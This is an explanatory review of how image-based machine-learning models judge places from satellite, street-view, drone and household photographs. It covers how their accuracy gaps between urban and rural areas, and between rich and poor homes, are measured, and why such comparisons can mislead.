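# Urban and rural bias in image-based machine assessments of places

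## How models judge places from images, and how a gap between town and country is measured

Image-based assessment of places uses machine-learning models to infer what a place is like from pictures. The pictures may come from a satellite, a camera car, a drone or a resident's phone. The output may be a map of fields and roads, an estimate of household wealth or a score for how pleasant a street looks. Governments and researchers use these models mainly because surveys and censuses are expensive and infrequent. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) lists Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi among the countries where poverty maps made this way have already been used to help decide which areas receive social assistance.

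Urban-rural bias here means a systematic difference in how well a model works for cities and for the countryside. The usual worry is that models perform worse on rural places because those places are sparsely documented. Whether they do depends a good deal on the task, the type of image, how "rural" is defined, and how the gap is calculated.

### Four tasks and four kinds of picture

In object recognition, a model names what a photograph shows, such as a stove or a bus. In land-cover segmentation, it assigns every pixel of an aerial picture to a class such as road, water or forest. In perception scoring, it estimates how safe, wealthy, lively or pleasant people would say a scene looks. In wealth estimation, it predicts a number that a survey team would otherwise have to collect by visiting households, often an index of possessions such as cars, refrigerators and washing machines.

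What counts as a correct answer differs between these tasks. Whether a pixel shows road is a matter of fact, apart from some ambiguity at the edges. A perception score is correct only relative to the people who did the rating. A wealth estimate is judged against an index, which can itself be wrong. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared a census index of household assets in Sri Lanka with an official estimate of consumption poverty. The asset index identified 17 of the 25 administrative divisions that the official estimate ranked poorest. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would therefore miss the other eight.

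Satellite images exist for practically everywhere, which makes them attractive for rural work, but even the sharpest show mostly roofs, and their detail varies enormously. *Segmenting across places*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, uses images from LoveDA, a land-cover dataset covering three Chinese cities and the rural districts around them. Each LoveDA pixel is 0.3 metres wide, so an image 1,024 pixels wide spans about 300 metres and shows individual houses and lanes. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images with 10-metre pixels, and a small farmhouse may fill just one of them. *How good are global layers for mapping rural settlements* compared eight satellite-based land-cover products on Chinese villages and found the 10-metre products better than the 30-metre ones in almost all scenarios.

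Street-view pictures show the walls of buildings, but only where someone has driven with a camera. Fan, Feng and Biljecki (2024) point out in *Coverage and bias of street view imagery in mapping the urban environment* that collection often skips smaller towns and rural areas. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation that traced thin rural coverage to Google's update schedule, which depends on population density and weather. Even in central London, where the road network is well covered, Fan and colleagues calculated that Google's pictures capture 62.4% of buildings and, on average, 12.4% of a building's facade. Non-residential buildings were over-represented. The figures for a village could be better or worse, but these suggest that pictures can miss much of a place even when they cover its roads well.

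Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Drone Photographs to Livability Mapping*, assembled drone pictures of 1,766 villages in 146 counties from a Chinese national project that trained village officials to fly consumer drones. They argue that sparse building and long distances make dense street-view collection hard in rural China, and that even a set of street pictures fails to convey the village as a whole. A drone can capture a whole village in one picture, but it loses the close-up detail. The analysis also uses just one panoramic picture per village, so the results depend a good deal on which picture is chosen.

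Villagers' own photographs show individual households in the most detail. *Beyond surveys* (2025) combines them with satellite images to estimate rural wealth in China, because they show wall finishes, the number of storeys, air conditioners and parked cars. Where nobody has taken such photographs, only satellite images are available. Even where photographs exist, they cover only the houses that someone chose to photograph.

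### How a model learns, and why it can fail elsewhere

A model of this kind is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. In training, it processes images, and a program compares its output for each one with a label (the answer attached to that image) and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the formula responds to whatever visual patterns accompanied the labels in the training set, including some that hold nearly everywhere and some that are local.

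*Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (Zhang and Chunara, 2022) uses roads as an example. Roads are long and narrow almost everywhere, but grey asphalt, lane markings and vehicles are signs of a road mainly in built-up districts. The paper's model traced straight, paved roads well and did poorly on curved and sandy ones. This can happen without any fault in the training, because asphalt was a useful clue in the training images but doesn't help to identify a farm track.

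Transfer means using a model in places that its training data did not cover. Zhang and colleagues mention a seagrass detector that performed well until its developer tried it at sites where the seagrass grew at a different density. It can be hard to tell how much of such a drop is due to transfer. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems built around changes of place, time or population, gives an example involving wheat. A model trained on European wheat fields might do badly on North American ones because the new fields look unfamiliar, or because the wheat there grows more thickly, which would make single heads hard to pick out even for a model trained on those fields. To separate these explanations, researchers need to keep the test fields fixed and compare a model that had some training data from them with a model that had none.

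Most comparisons of town and country have the same ambiguity. A low rural score may come from too little rural training data, or from the countryside being hard to judge from images, whatever the training data.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on which places are used to test it. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a satellite model's predictions of wealth in Africa correlated with survey wealth at 0.868 on new examples from the training setting and at 0.830 in ten countries excluded from training. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues measured how many of the poorest quarter of small administrative divisions a model could find from satellite and mobile-phone data. It found 87.0% when they set aside test divisions at random, and 82.9% when they set aside whole Divisional Secretariat Divisions, the 331 larger units that contain the small ones. The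 random split is an easier test because it places test divisions near those used in training, and neighbouring places resemble each other. In a harder test, they left out an entire province, and the share found ranged from 46.1% in the Northern Province to 94.4% in the Western.

### Missing images, missing labels, missing raters

People often put rural failures down to rural places being "missing from the data". That can mean at least three different things.

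Rural areas may have too few images, as with street view. With satellites, the images normally exist but the labels don't. Zhang and colleagues observe that the pictures have become cheap to collect, while labelling every pixel by hand is still expensive. One response is domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled images of a new place to adjust a model to it. The raters may also come from somewhere else, which matters most for perception scores. Deng and colleagues note that people's perception of an environment varies with their social and cultural background, and they describe earlier work that therefore invited residents who knew the area to do the scoring. A dataset could contain a hundred thousand village scenes and still reflect only the opinions of city dwellers. In *Combining deep learning and crowdsourcing geo-images to predict housing quality*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2022) had users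 rate the quality of houses in a large collection of photographs from rural China. This helps with the shortage of rural images and labels, but it helps with the shortage of local raters only to the extent that the users were rural people.

Adding village images does not make up for a lack of village raters, so it helps to know which is missing. Image counts can also be misleading. In the LoveDA training set that Zhang and colleagues used, rural images outnumber urban ones by 1,771 to 1,377. Zhang and Chunara add that accuracy can fall where objects are denser or more varied, even when the training samples are about the same size.

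Cities can be under-represented too. All 1,925 of the Sri Lankan divisions that counted as poor for training were rural, so the model had no example of a poor urban neighbourhood to learn from. Algama and colleagues say that this reflects the asset index and its cut-off, and does not show that Sri Lankan cities have no poverty.

### What counts as rural

"Urban" and "rural" have no single definition. Many countries set a minimum population for an urban area, which the World Bank notes is as low as 200 people in Denmark. In the Mexican survey data that Aiken and colleagues used, a municipality is rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500. In their American data, an area is rural if it is agricultural or sparsely populated and its largest place has fewer than 20,000 people. LoveDA labels whole districts as urban or rural according to their population density and level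 of economic development.

For international comparisons, the UN Statistical Commission in 2020 endorsed a common scheme, the Degree of Urbanisation. It lays a grid of one-kilometre squares over a country and sorts them by density and size. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), from the UN's population division, gives the thresholds:

| Class | People per km² | Total population of the cluster |
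|---|---|---|
| City | at least 1,500 | at least 50,000 |
| Town or semi-dense area | at least 300 | at least 5,000 |
| Rural area | everything else | no minimum |

The share of people counted as urban depends heavily on the definition. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global urban population far higher than reported, UN data show*, 81% of the world's population lives in cities and towns under the Degree of Urbanisation, while 58% is urban under national definitions. Much of the difference comes from towns. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that many countries, especially in Central and Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, count as rural many settlements that meet the common criteria for a town. The "rural" group may therefore include many market towns in one experiment and only villages and farms in another, in which case a five-point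 gap between urban and rural places would not mean the same thing in both.

The UN scheme is partly circular, because the labels used to check an image model themselves depend to some extent on another image model. The UN's population grid spreads census counts across the map partly according to built-up area, which software has detected in satellite images. UN DESA warns that where census figures are available only for large districts, a dense city can be classified as rural because its population has been averaged over a vast area.

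### Scoring a land-cover map

The standard measure for land cover is intersection over union, or IoU. For a given class, say road, it divides the pixels that the model correctly labels as road by all the pixels that either the model or the true map assigns to road:

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Suppose the true map has 100 road pixels and the model marks 90, of which 60 are correct. That gives 30 false positives and 40 false negatives, so the IoU is 60/130, or about 0.46. IoU is a strict measure, so the model scores below one half even though it found 60% of the road pixels and two-thirds of the pixels it marked were correct. The mean IoU is the average over all classes.

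In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the mean IoU was 0.639 for the rural group and 0.595 for the urban group, a difference of 0.044. Papers differ in how they convert such a difference into a relative gap. Zhang and colleagues divide it by the better group's score, which gives 6.9%. Zhang and Chunara divide by the worse group's score, which would give 7.4% here. The choice hardly matters for a gap this small, but with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 the first method gives 50% and the second 100%, so a percentage gap is of little use unless its denominator is stated.

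Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever group the model serves less well, regardless of the gap between groups. For the two scores above it is 0.595. Similarly, the poverty-mapping task in *WILDS* uses the lower of two correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas.

### Ten places and a model that knows one thing

Wealth is a number and not a class, so it needs other measures. R-squared compares a model's errors with those of a lazy rival that assigns the average to every place:

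R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared distances from the average)

A perfect model gets 1. A model no better than the lazy rival gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

In a hypothetical country, five villages have true wealth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five towns have 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A model gives every village a 3 and every town an 8. Within each group it is off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the squared errors sum to 10 per group and 20 in all. The average true wealth is 5.5, and the squared distances from it sum to 82.5. The national R-squared is 1 − 20/82.5, or about 0.76, which many people would call respectable.

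Within the villages, though, the average is 3 and the model always answers 3, so its predictions are the same as guessing the average every time. The squared errors total 10 either way, which makes R-squared zero. R-squared is also zero within the towns. The model can tell a village from a town, but it can't distinguish between villages or between towns.

Three further measures pick up different things. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at whether the predictions put places in the right order, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. Mean signed error is the average of prediction minus truth, so that overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Recall of the poorest fifth is the share of the truly poorest fifth of places that also appear in the model's own poorest fifth. For the ten places they come out as follows, if one breaks ties at random:

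| Measure | All ten places | Villages only | Towns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | none (all tied) | none (all tied) |
| Mean signed error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the poorest fifth, on average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the bottom row, the poorest fifth nationally is two villages. The model cannot distinguish among the five villages, so it finds on average 0.8 of those two, a recall of 0.4. Random selection would give a recall of 0.2 in each column, so within a group the model performs exactly at chance. Algama and colleagues point out that because the selected set and the truly poor set are the same size, every poor place the model misses is matched by a less poor place it wrongly selects, so recall measures both mistakes. Their best models reached a recall of 0.83 when selecting the poorest quarter of Sri Lankan divisions, compared with 0.45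 for picking the places that are darkest at night and 0.25 for chance.

Mean signed error reveals a bias that the other measures miss, although it seems to add nothing in the table. If the model gives every village a 4 and every town a 7, the order of places is unchanged, and so are the rank correlation and the recall. But the model now overestimates the wealth of villages by 1 on average and underestimates that of towns by 1. This pattern, called shrinkage toward the mean, is common in wealth predictions.

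Comparing correlation or R-squared between urban and rural places can also mislead, because both measures depend on how much the true values vary within each group. Suppose squared errors average 1 in both groups, while the variance of true wealth is 4 among villages and 2 among towns. R-squared is then 0.75 for the villages and 0.5 for the towns, although the errors are equally large. In Sri Lanka, the rank correlation was 0.756 among rural divisions and 0.516 among urban ones. The model may perform worse in cities, but Algama and colleagues name the narrow range of urban values as one possible reason for their result, and they do not claim to have identified the cause.

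### Fairness criteria that conflict

*Individual* fairness means that similar individuals receive similar treatment, while *group* fairness means that whole groups receive statistically comparable treatment. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) draws this standard distinction and adds that there can be a trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. Comparisons of town and country concern group fairness, but the definition leaves open what should be comparable.

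Equal accuracy is a poor standard on its own, because a model can meet it by doing badly in both town and country. A land-cover model that scores 0.45 in both towns and villages is less accurate in each than one that scores 0.60 in towns and 0.50 in villages. For this reason, Zhang and Chunara report worst-group results alongside the gap. Judged by the worst-served group, the second model is better than the first, and a third that scores 0.70 in towns and 0.52 in villages is better than both, even though it has the widest gap.

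Methods designed to help the weakest group do not always do so. *FairRSFM* (2026) tests large satellite-image models across types of vegetation and landscape, rather than town and country. On one land-cover benchmark, a debiasing method called BOLP raised the overall score from 60.09% to 62.75% and the worst group's score from 46.12% to 50.27%. With the same model on a different benchmark, BOLP lowered both scores. On that second benchmark, GroupDRO, a method that gives extra weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, raised the worst group's score from 33.75% to 37.16%.

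A third criterion is that the model should not systematically overestimate or underestimate either group. The ten-place model meets it, with a mean signed error of zero for both towns and villages, even though its predictions are useless within either group. A model that gets every town right but adds 7 to the wealth of every village fails, even though it ranks the places within each group perfectly and so has a rank correlation of 1 for both. Its two lowest predictions, 6 and 7, are for towns, so a government that used it to help the poorest fifth of places would give nothing to any village.

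That last failure concerns the fourth criterion, a fair share of whatever the map helps to allocate, which can mean two things. One is that villages and towns are selected at the same rate, which here would be one village and one town. The other is that each group gets the share it would get if true wealth were known, which here is two villages and no town. Aiken and colleagues use the second definition when they simulate aid programmes. The original ten-place model meets it because both of its picks are villages, though more often than not at least one of them is the wrong village.

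The most important criterion depends on what the map is for. An agency that works only in rural districts needs villages ranked well against each other, and an error that is the same for every village doesn't change that ranking. But the same error can change who is left out when a national programme divides one budget between town and country.

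## Photo collections: which places object recognition learned from

Most object-recognition models learn from photographs that developers gathered from the web. For years developers relied on the same few free collections, because a new one is expensive to build. If those photographs come mainly from rich countries, a model may recognise an American stove but not a Nigerian one. The main studies of this problem compare countries and household incomes, so they provide indirect evidence about villages.

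### ImageNet and Open Images

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google examined two of these collections in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). The ImageNet release they studied had about 14 million pictures, and Open Images had about 9 million. Neither collection records where its pictures come from, so the team inferred each picture's country from accompanying text and data linked to its web address. They could do this for roughly 2 million of the Open Images pictures and a smaller share of ImageNet.

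Of the Open Images pictures that researchers could trace to a country, more than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. About 45% of the traceable ImageNet pictures came from the United States. China supplied 1% of each collection's traceable pictures and India about 2%. The traceable pictures may differ from the rest, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to change the broad pattern.

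The researchers also tested whether the skew affected how well models classified pictures. Raters in Hyderabad searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and showed a community they identified with. On the raters' pictures of bridegrooms, models trained on either collection gave the correct label a much lower probability than they did on the standard test pictures. The ImageNet model tended to label Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. Because web search itself relies partly on image classifiers, the test may have missed the pictures that are hardest for a machine to classify.

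### Household photographs sorted by income

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial systems on Dollar Street, a collection of pictures that photographers took in homes around the world. It lists each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Their version covered 264 homes in 54 countries. They dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 pictures of 117 kinds of object.

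"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" used pictures of household objects to test the cloud services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM offered in February 2019, and one model trained only on public data. Each system could make five guesses, and human annotators judged whether any of them matched the label. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for pictures from the United States than for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some errors came from objects that look different in poorer homes. Microsoft's system, for example, labeled a bar of soap in Nepal as food, cheese, bread, cake or a sandwich. Other errors seemed to come from objects in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

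Poor homes are mostly in poor countries, so the difference in accuracy between richer and poorer homes might only have reflected differences between countries. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 2,221 pictures from India, and accuracy still rose with income. Both country and income seem to affect accuracy.

The labels probably account for part of the gap, though. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerator" in a poor home could mean pots and pans used to keep things cool. A system that answered "pot" would have been marked wrong even though it had identified the object correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a later version of Dollar Street, an average of 38.25% of the pictures under a given label showed some other object, according to a language model's comparison. One picture filed under toothpaste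 shows charcoal, which a household in Malawi used to clean teeth.

### Newer collections, traced through their captions

Recent models learn from far larger collections of captioned pictures. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used the captions to work out which countries three of these collections show: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, roads, flags and wedding dresses, and sampled up to a million picture-caption pairs for each. A language model picked out any place name in the caption, a program looked it up in a database of places, and the language model then chose a country using the closest matches. This last step helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. Because a caption that mentions a house may belong to a picture of the people who live there, a separate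 classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions with an identifiable country. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). Basu and colleagues also compared the shares in Re-LAION2B-en with real-world figures for eight of the 20 things, using the number of households for houses, for example. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the share expected from those figures. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often among them.

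These results leave out the 55.1% of pictures in Re-LAION2B-en whose captions gave no usable location. The figure was 16.8% for hotels, which people advertise by location, but 83.0% for kitchens and 84.8% for living rooms. The method therefore works worst indoors, where the Dollar Street gap arises. Regional shares also depend on the language of the captions. South America's share was 26.4% among the Spanish captions.

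More pictures of a country do not guarantee more variety. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. It equals 1 if all the pictures are identical, and the total number of pictures if no two are alike. Across countries, the rank correlation between the number of pictures and their diversity was moderate, averaging 0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en and 0.67 in DataComp1B. Norway had 715 road pictures with a score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads in scenery, while the Mexican ones also included people and cars. Some of that variety has little to do with roads, so a higher score is not always better. But the result suggests that doubling the number of pictures from a country could add very little if the new ones show the same kinds of place. Image generators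 have a related problem. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared four of them across 16 countries and found less variety in the newer ones.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Dollar Street remains a standard test, and there is now a second, *GeoDE*. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) created it by paying more than 4,500 people to take new photographs of 40 kinds of object. The collection has 61,940 pictures, spread roughly evenly over six world regions. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, was 85.8% accurate on pictures from Europe and 78.7% accurate on those from Africa. The differences for single objects were much larger. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, where most pictures came from China, Japan and South Korea.

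The largest model in *SigLIP 2* (2025), a newer family of the same general type as CLIP, scored 95.7% on GeoDE but only 57.2% on Dollar Street, where its highest and lowest scores by income group differed by 28.3 percentage points. The paper's results allow eight comparisons with the previous generation at the same model size and image resolution. The income gap shrank in all eight, but by no more than 1.6 points.

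The gap has not necessarily tripled since 2019, because the two tests used different scoring methods. DeVries and colleagues had people judge five guesses, whereas the *SigLIP 2* test uses a fixed translation of Dollar Street's labels into ImageNet's categories, which is probably stricter about a straw mat labelled "bed". GeoDE is an easier test by design, because its contributors had to photograph one object at a time, in good light, filling at least a quarter of the frame.

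Other recent results point the same way:

- In *DINOv3* (2025), a model that learns from pictures without captions scored 23% lower on the poorest homes than on the richest, while middle-income and rich homes came out about equal. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was a little over 14%, down from more than 17% for its predecessor.
- *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) gives error rates on GeoDE of 6.0% after training on one billion examples, 4.9% after ten billion and 4.8% after a hundred billion. The last tenfold increase hardly helped.
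- In *STAMP* (2026), which compares many models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, the better models gained more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones. The incomes in that set start at $210 a month, so it omits the very poor homes where DeVries and colleagues found the lowest accuracy.

Accuracy has risen nearly everywhere and the gap between continents has narrowed somewhat, but the gap between rich and poor homes has barely changed. These tests do not cover the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which might do better.

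Nwatu and colleagues got a larger reduction by asking models to find "an object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "a bed", which lets a straw mat count. This cut the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for a SigLIP 2 model. It also lowered CLIP's overall recall, because the model sometimes returned plates when asked for something that cleans plates. Naming both the object and its use worked better, as recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell only slightly for richer ones.

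### From poor homes to rural homes

None of these studies divides its photographs into urban and rural. DeVries and colleagues sorted pictures by country and income, Ramaswamy and colleagues by region, and Basu and colleagues by country. Rural households are often poorer, but poor households can also be urban, so a low income doesn't reliably indicate a rural home.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of objects in poor homes and 90% in rich homes, wherever the home is. If 70% of rural homes and 30% of urban homes are poor, the model will score 83% in rural areas and 87% in urban ones. Rural users get worse service, which is enough to know if the only question is who is badly served. But location plays no part in the errors, so adding pictures of prosperous farmhouses would not fix them. Testing whether rural location itself matters would require comparing urban and rural homes with similar incomes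 in the same country. The Indian test separates the effect of income from that of country, but not from that of rural location.

There is reason to expect some rural effect, since wood stoves, outdoor toilets and wells are probably more common in villages at any given income, and DeVries and colleagues traced errors to unfamiliar objects and surroundings. But a well-off village house may contain the same refrigerator and rice cooker as a city flat. The effect could easily be large for kitchens and absent for phones.

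The closest to direct evidence comes from a different task, working out where a photograph was taken. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four multimodal models and found that all four were less accurate for less populous cities. Population mattered more than whether the city was in a developed country. This is consistent with the idea that models do worse on less documented places, but the comparison included only cities, and failing to tell one small city from another is quite different from failing to recognise a stove.

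Some existing data could support a proper test. GeoDE's contributors had to switch on their camera's location function, so anyone with the coordinates could sort the pictures using the UN's one-kilometre grid. Basu and colleagues' method extracts a place name before it assigns a country, and those places could be sorted by population. The method would first need checking on villages, because the largest of its three accuracy tests used only places with at least 10,000 inhabitants.

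### Collecting photographs by region

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much it helps to photograph the missing places. They replaced 29,820 of a model's 38,353 ImageNet training pictures with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same so that a larger training set could not explain any gain. Average accuracy on separate GeoDE test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. It rose by 24.0 points in Africa and 20.1 in Europe, which reduced the difference between them from 7.2 points to 3.3.

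Most of that gain probably has little to do with geography. Europe, already the best-served region, gained almost as much as Africa. The new training pictures and the test pictures came from the same project and followed the same instructions, and that similarity alone can raise accuracy. Dollar Street is a fairer test, because other people took its pictures in other ways. On the 13 kinds of object that the two collections share, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Light fixtures improved from 36% to 63% and cooking pots from 49% to 61%, while stoves fell from 89% to 85% and dustbins from 76% to 68%. The nine-point gain is an average over rich and poor homes, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy gap between them shrank.

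In another experiment, the team added pictures from one region at a time. Accuracy rose both in that region and in Europe, but the relative gain was larger in the region itself, which is better evidence that local pictures carry local information. Accuracy was still rising when the team ran out of pictures to add.

Each picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time, so the 29,820 training pictures cost about $32,000. That is expensive compared with downloading pictures from the web, but a government that wants a model to work in its own villages could afford it. Deciding what to photograph is harder. Nwatu and colleagues listed 100 of the rarest household objects in their version of Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them among the categories of seven well-known collections. ImageNet had eight, and GeoDE, which has 40 categories, had none. A rural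 collection would need a list of objects drawn up with villagers. It would also need a quota for villages within each region, because GeoDE's regional quotas could be filled entirely from large cities.

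## Street-view scores: a perception model built on 56 cities

Many of the models that rate how safe, wealthy or lively a street looks were trained on Place Pulse 2.0, a dataset whose pictures all come from cities.

### From votes to scores

Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) describe in *Deep Learning the City* how they laid an even grid of points over 56 cities in 28 countries and collected 110,988 Google Street View pictures at those points, dated 2007 to 2012. About 65% of the pictures show cities in Europe and North America, 10% show cities in Asia, and less than 5% show the three African cities. City boundaries often include some open land, so a few of the pictures probably look rural, but the team did not set out to sample villages.

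The labels came from an online game in which players saw two random pictures side by side and chose the one that looked safer, livelier, wealthier, more beautiful, more boring or more depressing, depending on the question. Between 2013 and 2016, 81,630 volunteers made about 1.17 million choices. The team recruited them partly through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in subjects such as online games and architecture. Of the volunteers, 31.4% were in the United States and 22.4% in India.

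Asking people to compare pictures ranks them more accurately than asking for a mark out of ten, but it doesn't directly produce scores. The usual way to calculate scores is to treat each comparison as a match between two pictures. In TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, every picture starts with the same rating, which rises with each win and falls with each loss, and changes more after an unexpected result. A stable rating takes 24 to 36 comparisons per picture, but Dubey and colleagues had an average of 3.35 per picture for each question. They therefore trained a neural network to predict the volunteers' choices and used its predictions as the missing comparisons.

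The network reduces each of the two pictures to a list of visual features. One part of it predicts the winner from the two lists. A second part gives each picture a score, f, and training penalises the network when the scores contradict the volunteer's choice:

penalty = max(0, f(loser) − f(winner))²

If the picture the volunteer chose scores 6 and the other scores 4, the penalty is zero. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 4. Training adjusts the network to minimize these penalties together with the errors in predicting winners.

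On choices held back from training, the best network picked the safer-looking picture 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 65.7% for "wealthier" and 62.8% for "more depressing". No model could reach 100%, because people disagree. Dividing the choices at random instead of by city made the test easier, because it covered the same 56 cities as the training data and could include pictures that the network had already processed in other pairings. The team also ran the network on 22,282 pictures from six new cities, including Durban and Seoul, but without human ratings there, they could only check by eye whether the scores looked sensible.

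Another of their experiments suggests what adding villages would require. They trained networks on 73,806 comparisons from an older four-city collection and, separately, on the same number from the 56 cities, then tested both on the 56-city data. The extra variety raised one network's accuracy from 60.9% to 66.2%, but the strongest network's only from 64.1% to 64.2%. The strongest network reached 73.5% with more than three times as many comparisons. A small set of village pictures might therefore do little for a large network unless many people rate them.

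### City scores on country roads

Dubey and colleagues scored each picture by having the trained network judge it in 30 random pairings, feeding the results into TrueSkill and rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 10. The scores are relative, so a village lane that gets a 3 for liveliness would lose most of its pairings with city streets. The lane may indeed be less lively, but that doesn't help a county government compare its villages with each other. If nearly all of them score between 2 and 3, the model may be of little use for ranking them.

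The scores themselves may also be unreliable. The errors that Dubey and colleagues report include rating forest-lined highways as highly safe and overcast scenes as highly boring. The network's scores for the six qualities also overlap, with a squared correlation of 0.71 between liveliness and beauty. That may be reasonable in a city, where handsome streets often attract people, but a model that partly uses one quality as a sign of the other would misjudge a quiet valley that is beautiful but not lively. None of the studies described here tested this on villages, but *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that models trained on Place Pulse predict poorly for developing regions.

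Ito, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included two of these models in *ZenSVI*, a free program that anyone can now use to download street-level pictures, analyse them and map the results. The first model sorts each picture into one of five levels for each quality, and the correct level is among its two most probable answers 66.03% of the time. Guessing would give 40% if the levels were equally common. The second model is 61.6% to 77.1% accurate, depending on which quality it rates.

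Both models will score a rural picture. One example scene in the *ZenSVI* paper received 7.0 for beauty and 5.8 for wealth, although the software detected no building in it. The package also contains a model that recognises types of scene, including farms and field roads. Users could run it first and set aside pictures unlike anything in Place Pulse, but this step is optional. Ito and colleagues observe that places with a mixture of buildings, vehicles and plants tend to score higher for safety and liveliness, while monotonous streets score higher for boredom. Sparse village roads would therefore probably get unfavourable scores, whatever their residents think of them.

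### A thousand raters in five countries

Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the second of these models with new human ratings in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*. They recruited 200 people in each of five places: Santiago, greater Amsterdam, Nigeria, Singapore, and the area of San Francisco and Santa Clara. Each person compared 50 pairs of pictures, five for each of ten questions. The pairs were drawn from 400 pictures, 80 each from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco. Six of the questions came from Place Pulse. The other four asked which place looked greener and which one the rater would rather live near, walk in or cycle in.

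The model's median scores were 15% to 70% higher than the human scores on the four positive qualities (safe, lively, wealthy and beautiful). On the negative qualities they were up to 32% lower, although the difference for "depressing" was about 1% and not statistically significant. The model therefore seems to rate city streets too favorably.

But the two sets of scores are on different scales. Quintana and colleagues stress that the human scores are relative to the other pictures in the set of 400. The model learned to separate the top and bottom 5% of Place Pulse pictures, and its score is the probability that a picture belongs to the top group, multiplied by ten. The 400 pictures were taken in city centres, by day and in clear weather, whereas Place Pulse covers whole cities. Central streets in sunshine may well be livelier and less boring than the average Place Pulse scene, in which case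 some of the optimism would be correct. Comparing how the model and the raters rank the pictures would avoid this problem.

The model rated Abuja as 31% more depressing than people did and San Francisco as 37% less depressing. A simple shift in scale would not explain this, because it would move both cities in the same direction. The model may have misjudged Abuja, or it may spread all places further apart than people do because it was trained only on extreme examples. Either would matter to a planner using the scores to compare a rich city with a poorer one. For perceived wealth, though, the model's score for Abuja was only about 8% higher than people's, and the difference was not significant.

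The pictures all come from cities, and the selection process made them even more urban. Quintana and colleagues first sampled pictures from a small square in each city centre. In Abuja, where most of the available pictures showed highways, they chose a more built-up area by hand. They then removed pictures with too little visual variety and repeated the sampling to avoid highways and deserted roads. These steps make sense for a study of city streets, but they exclude the scenes most like the countryside. The results show that a model trained on 56 cities can be inaccurate in others, so errors in villages are likely, but they don't show how large those errors would be or in which direction.

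### Where the camera cars go

A perception map also depends on which streets have pictures. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* maps over- and under-sampled areas in 28 cities. Each map shows the actual distribution of pictures minus the distribution expected if cars covered every road equally often. In Los Angeles, Google had 12 to 14 pictures of a suburban street in well-covered areas like Beverly Hills, but only 4 or 5 of a similar street in areas like Compton. Almost every street in the city had some coverage, so a simple count of covered roads would have missed the difference.

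This can distort an average. Suppose two districts have the same number of streets, one with 13 pictures per street and a safety score of 7, the other with 4.5 pictures per street and a score of 5. The average over streets is 6, but the average over pictures is about 6.5. The same would happen in a county where the market town has dense coverage and the villages have little. Averaging the scores within each street first would solve the problem for streets that have at least one picture.

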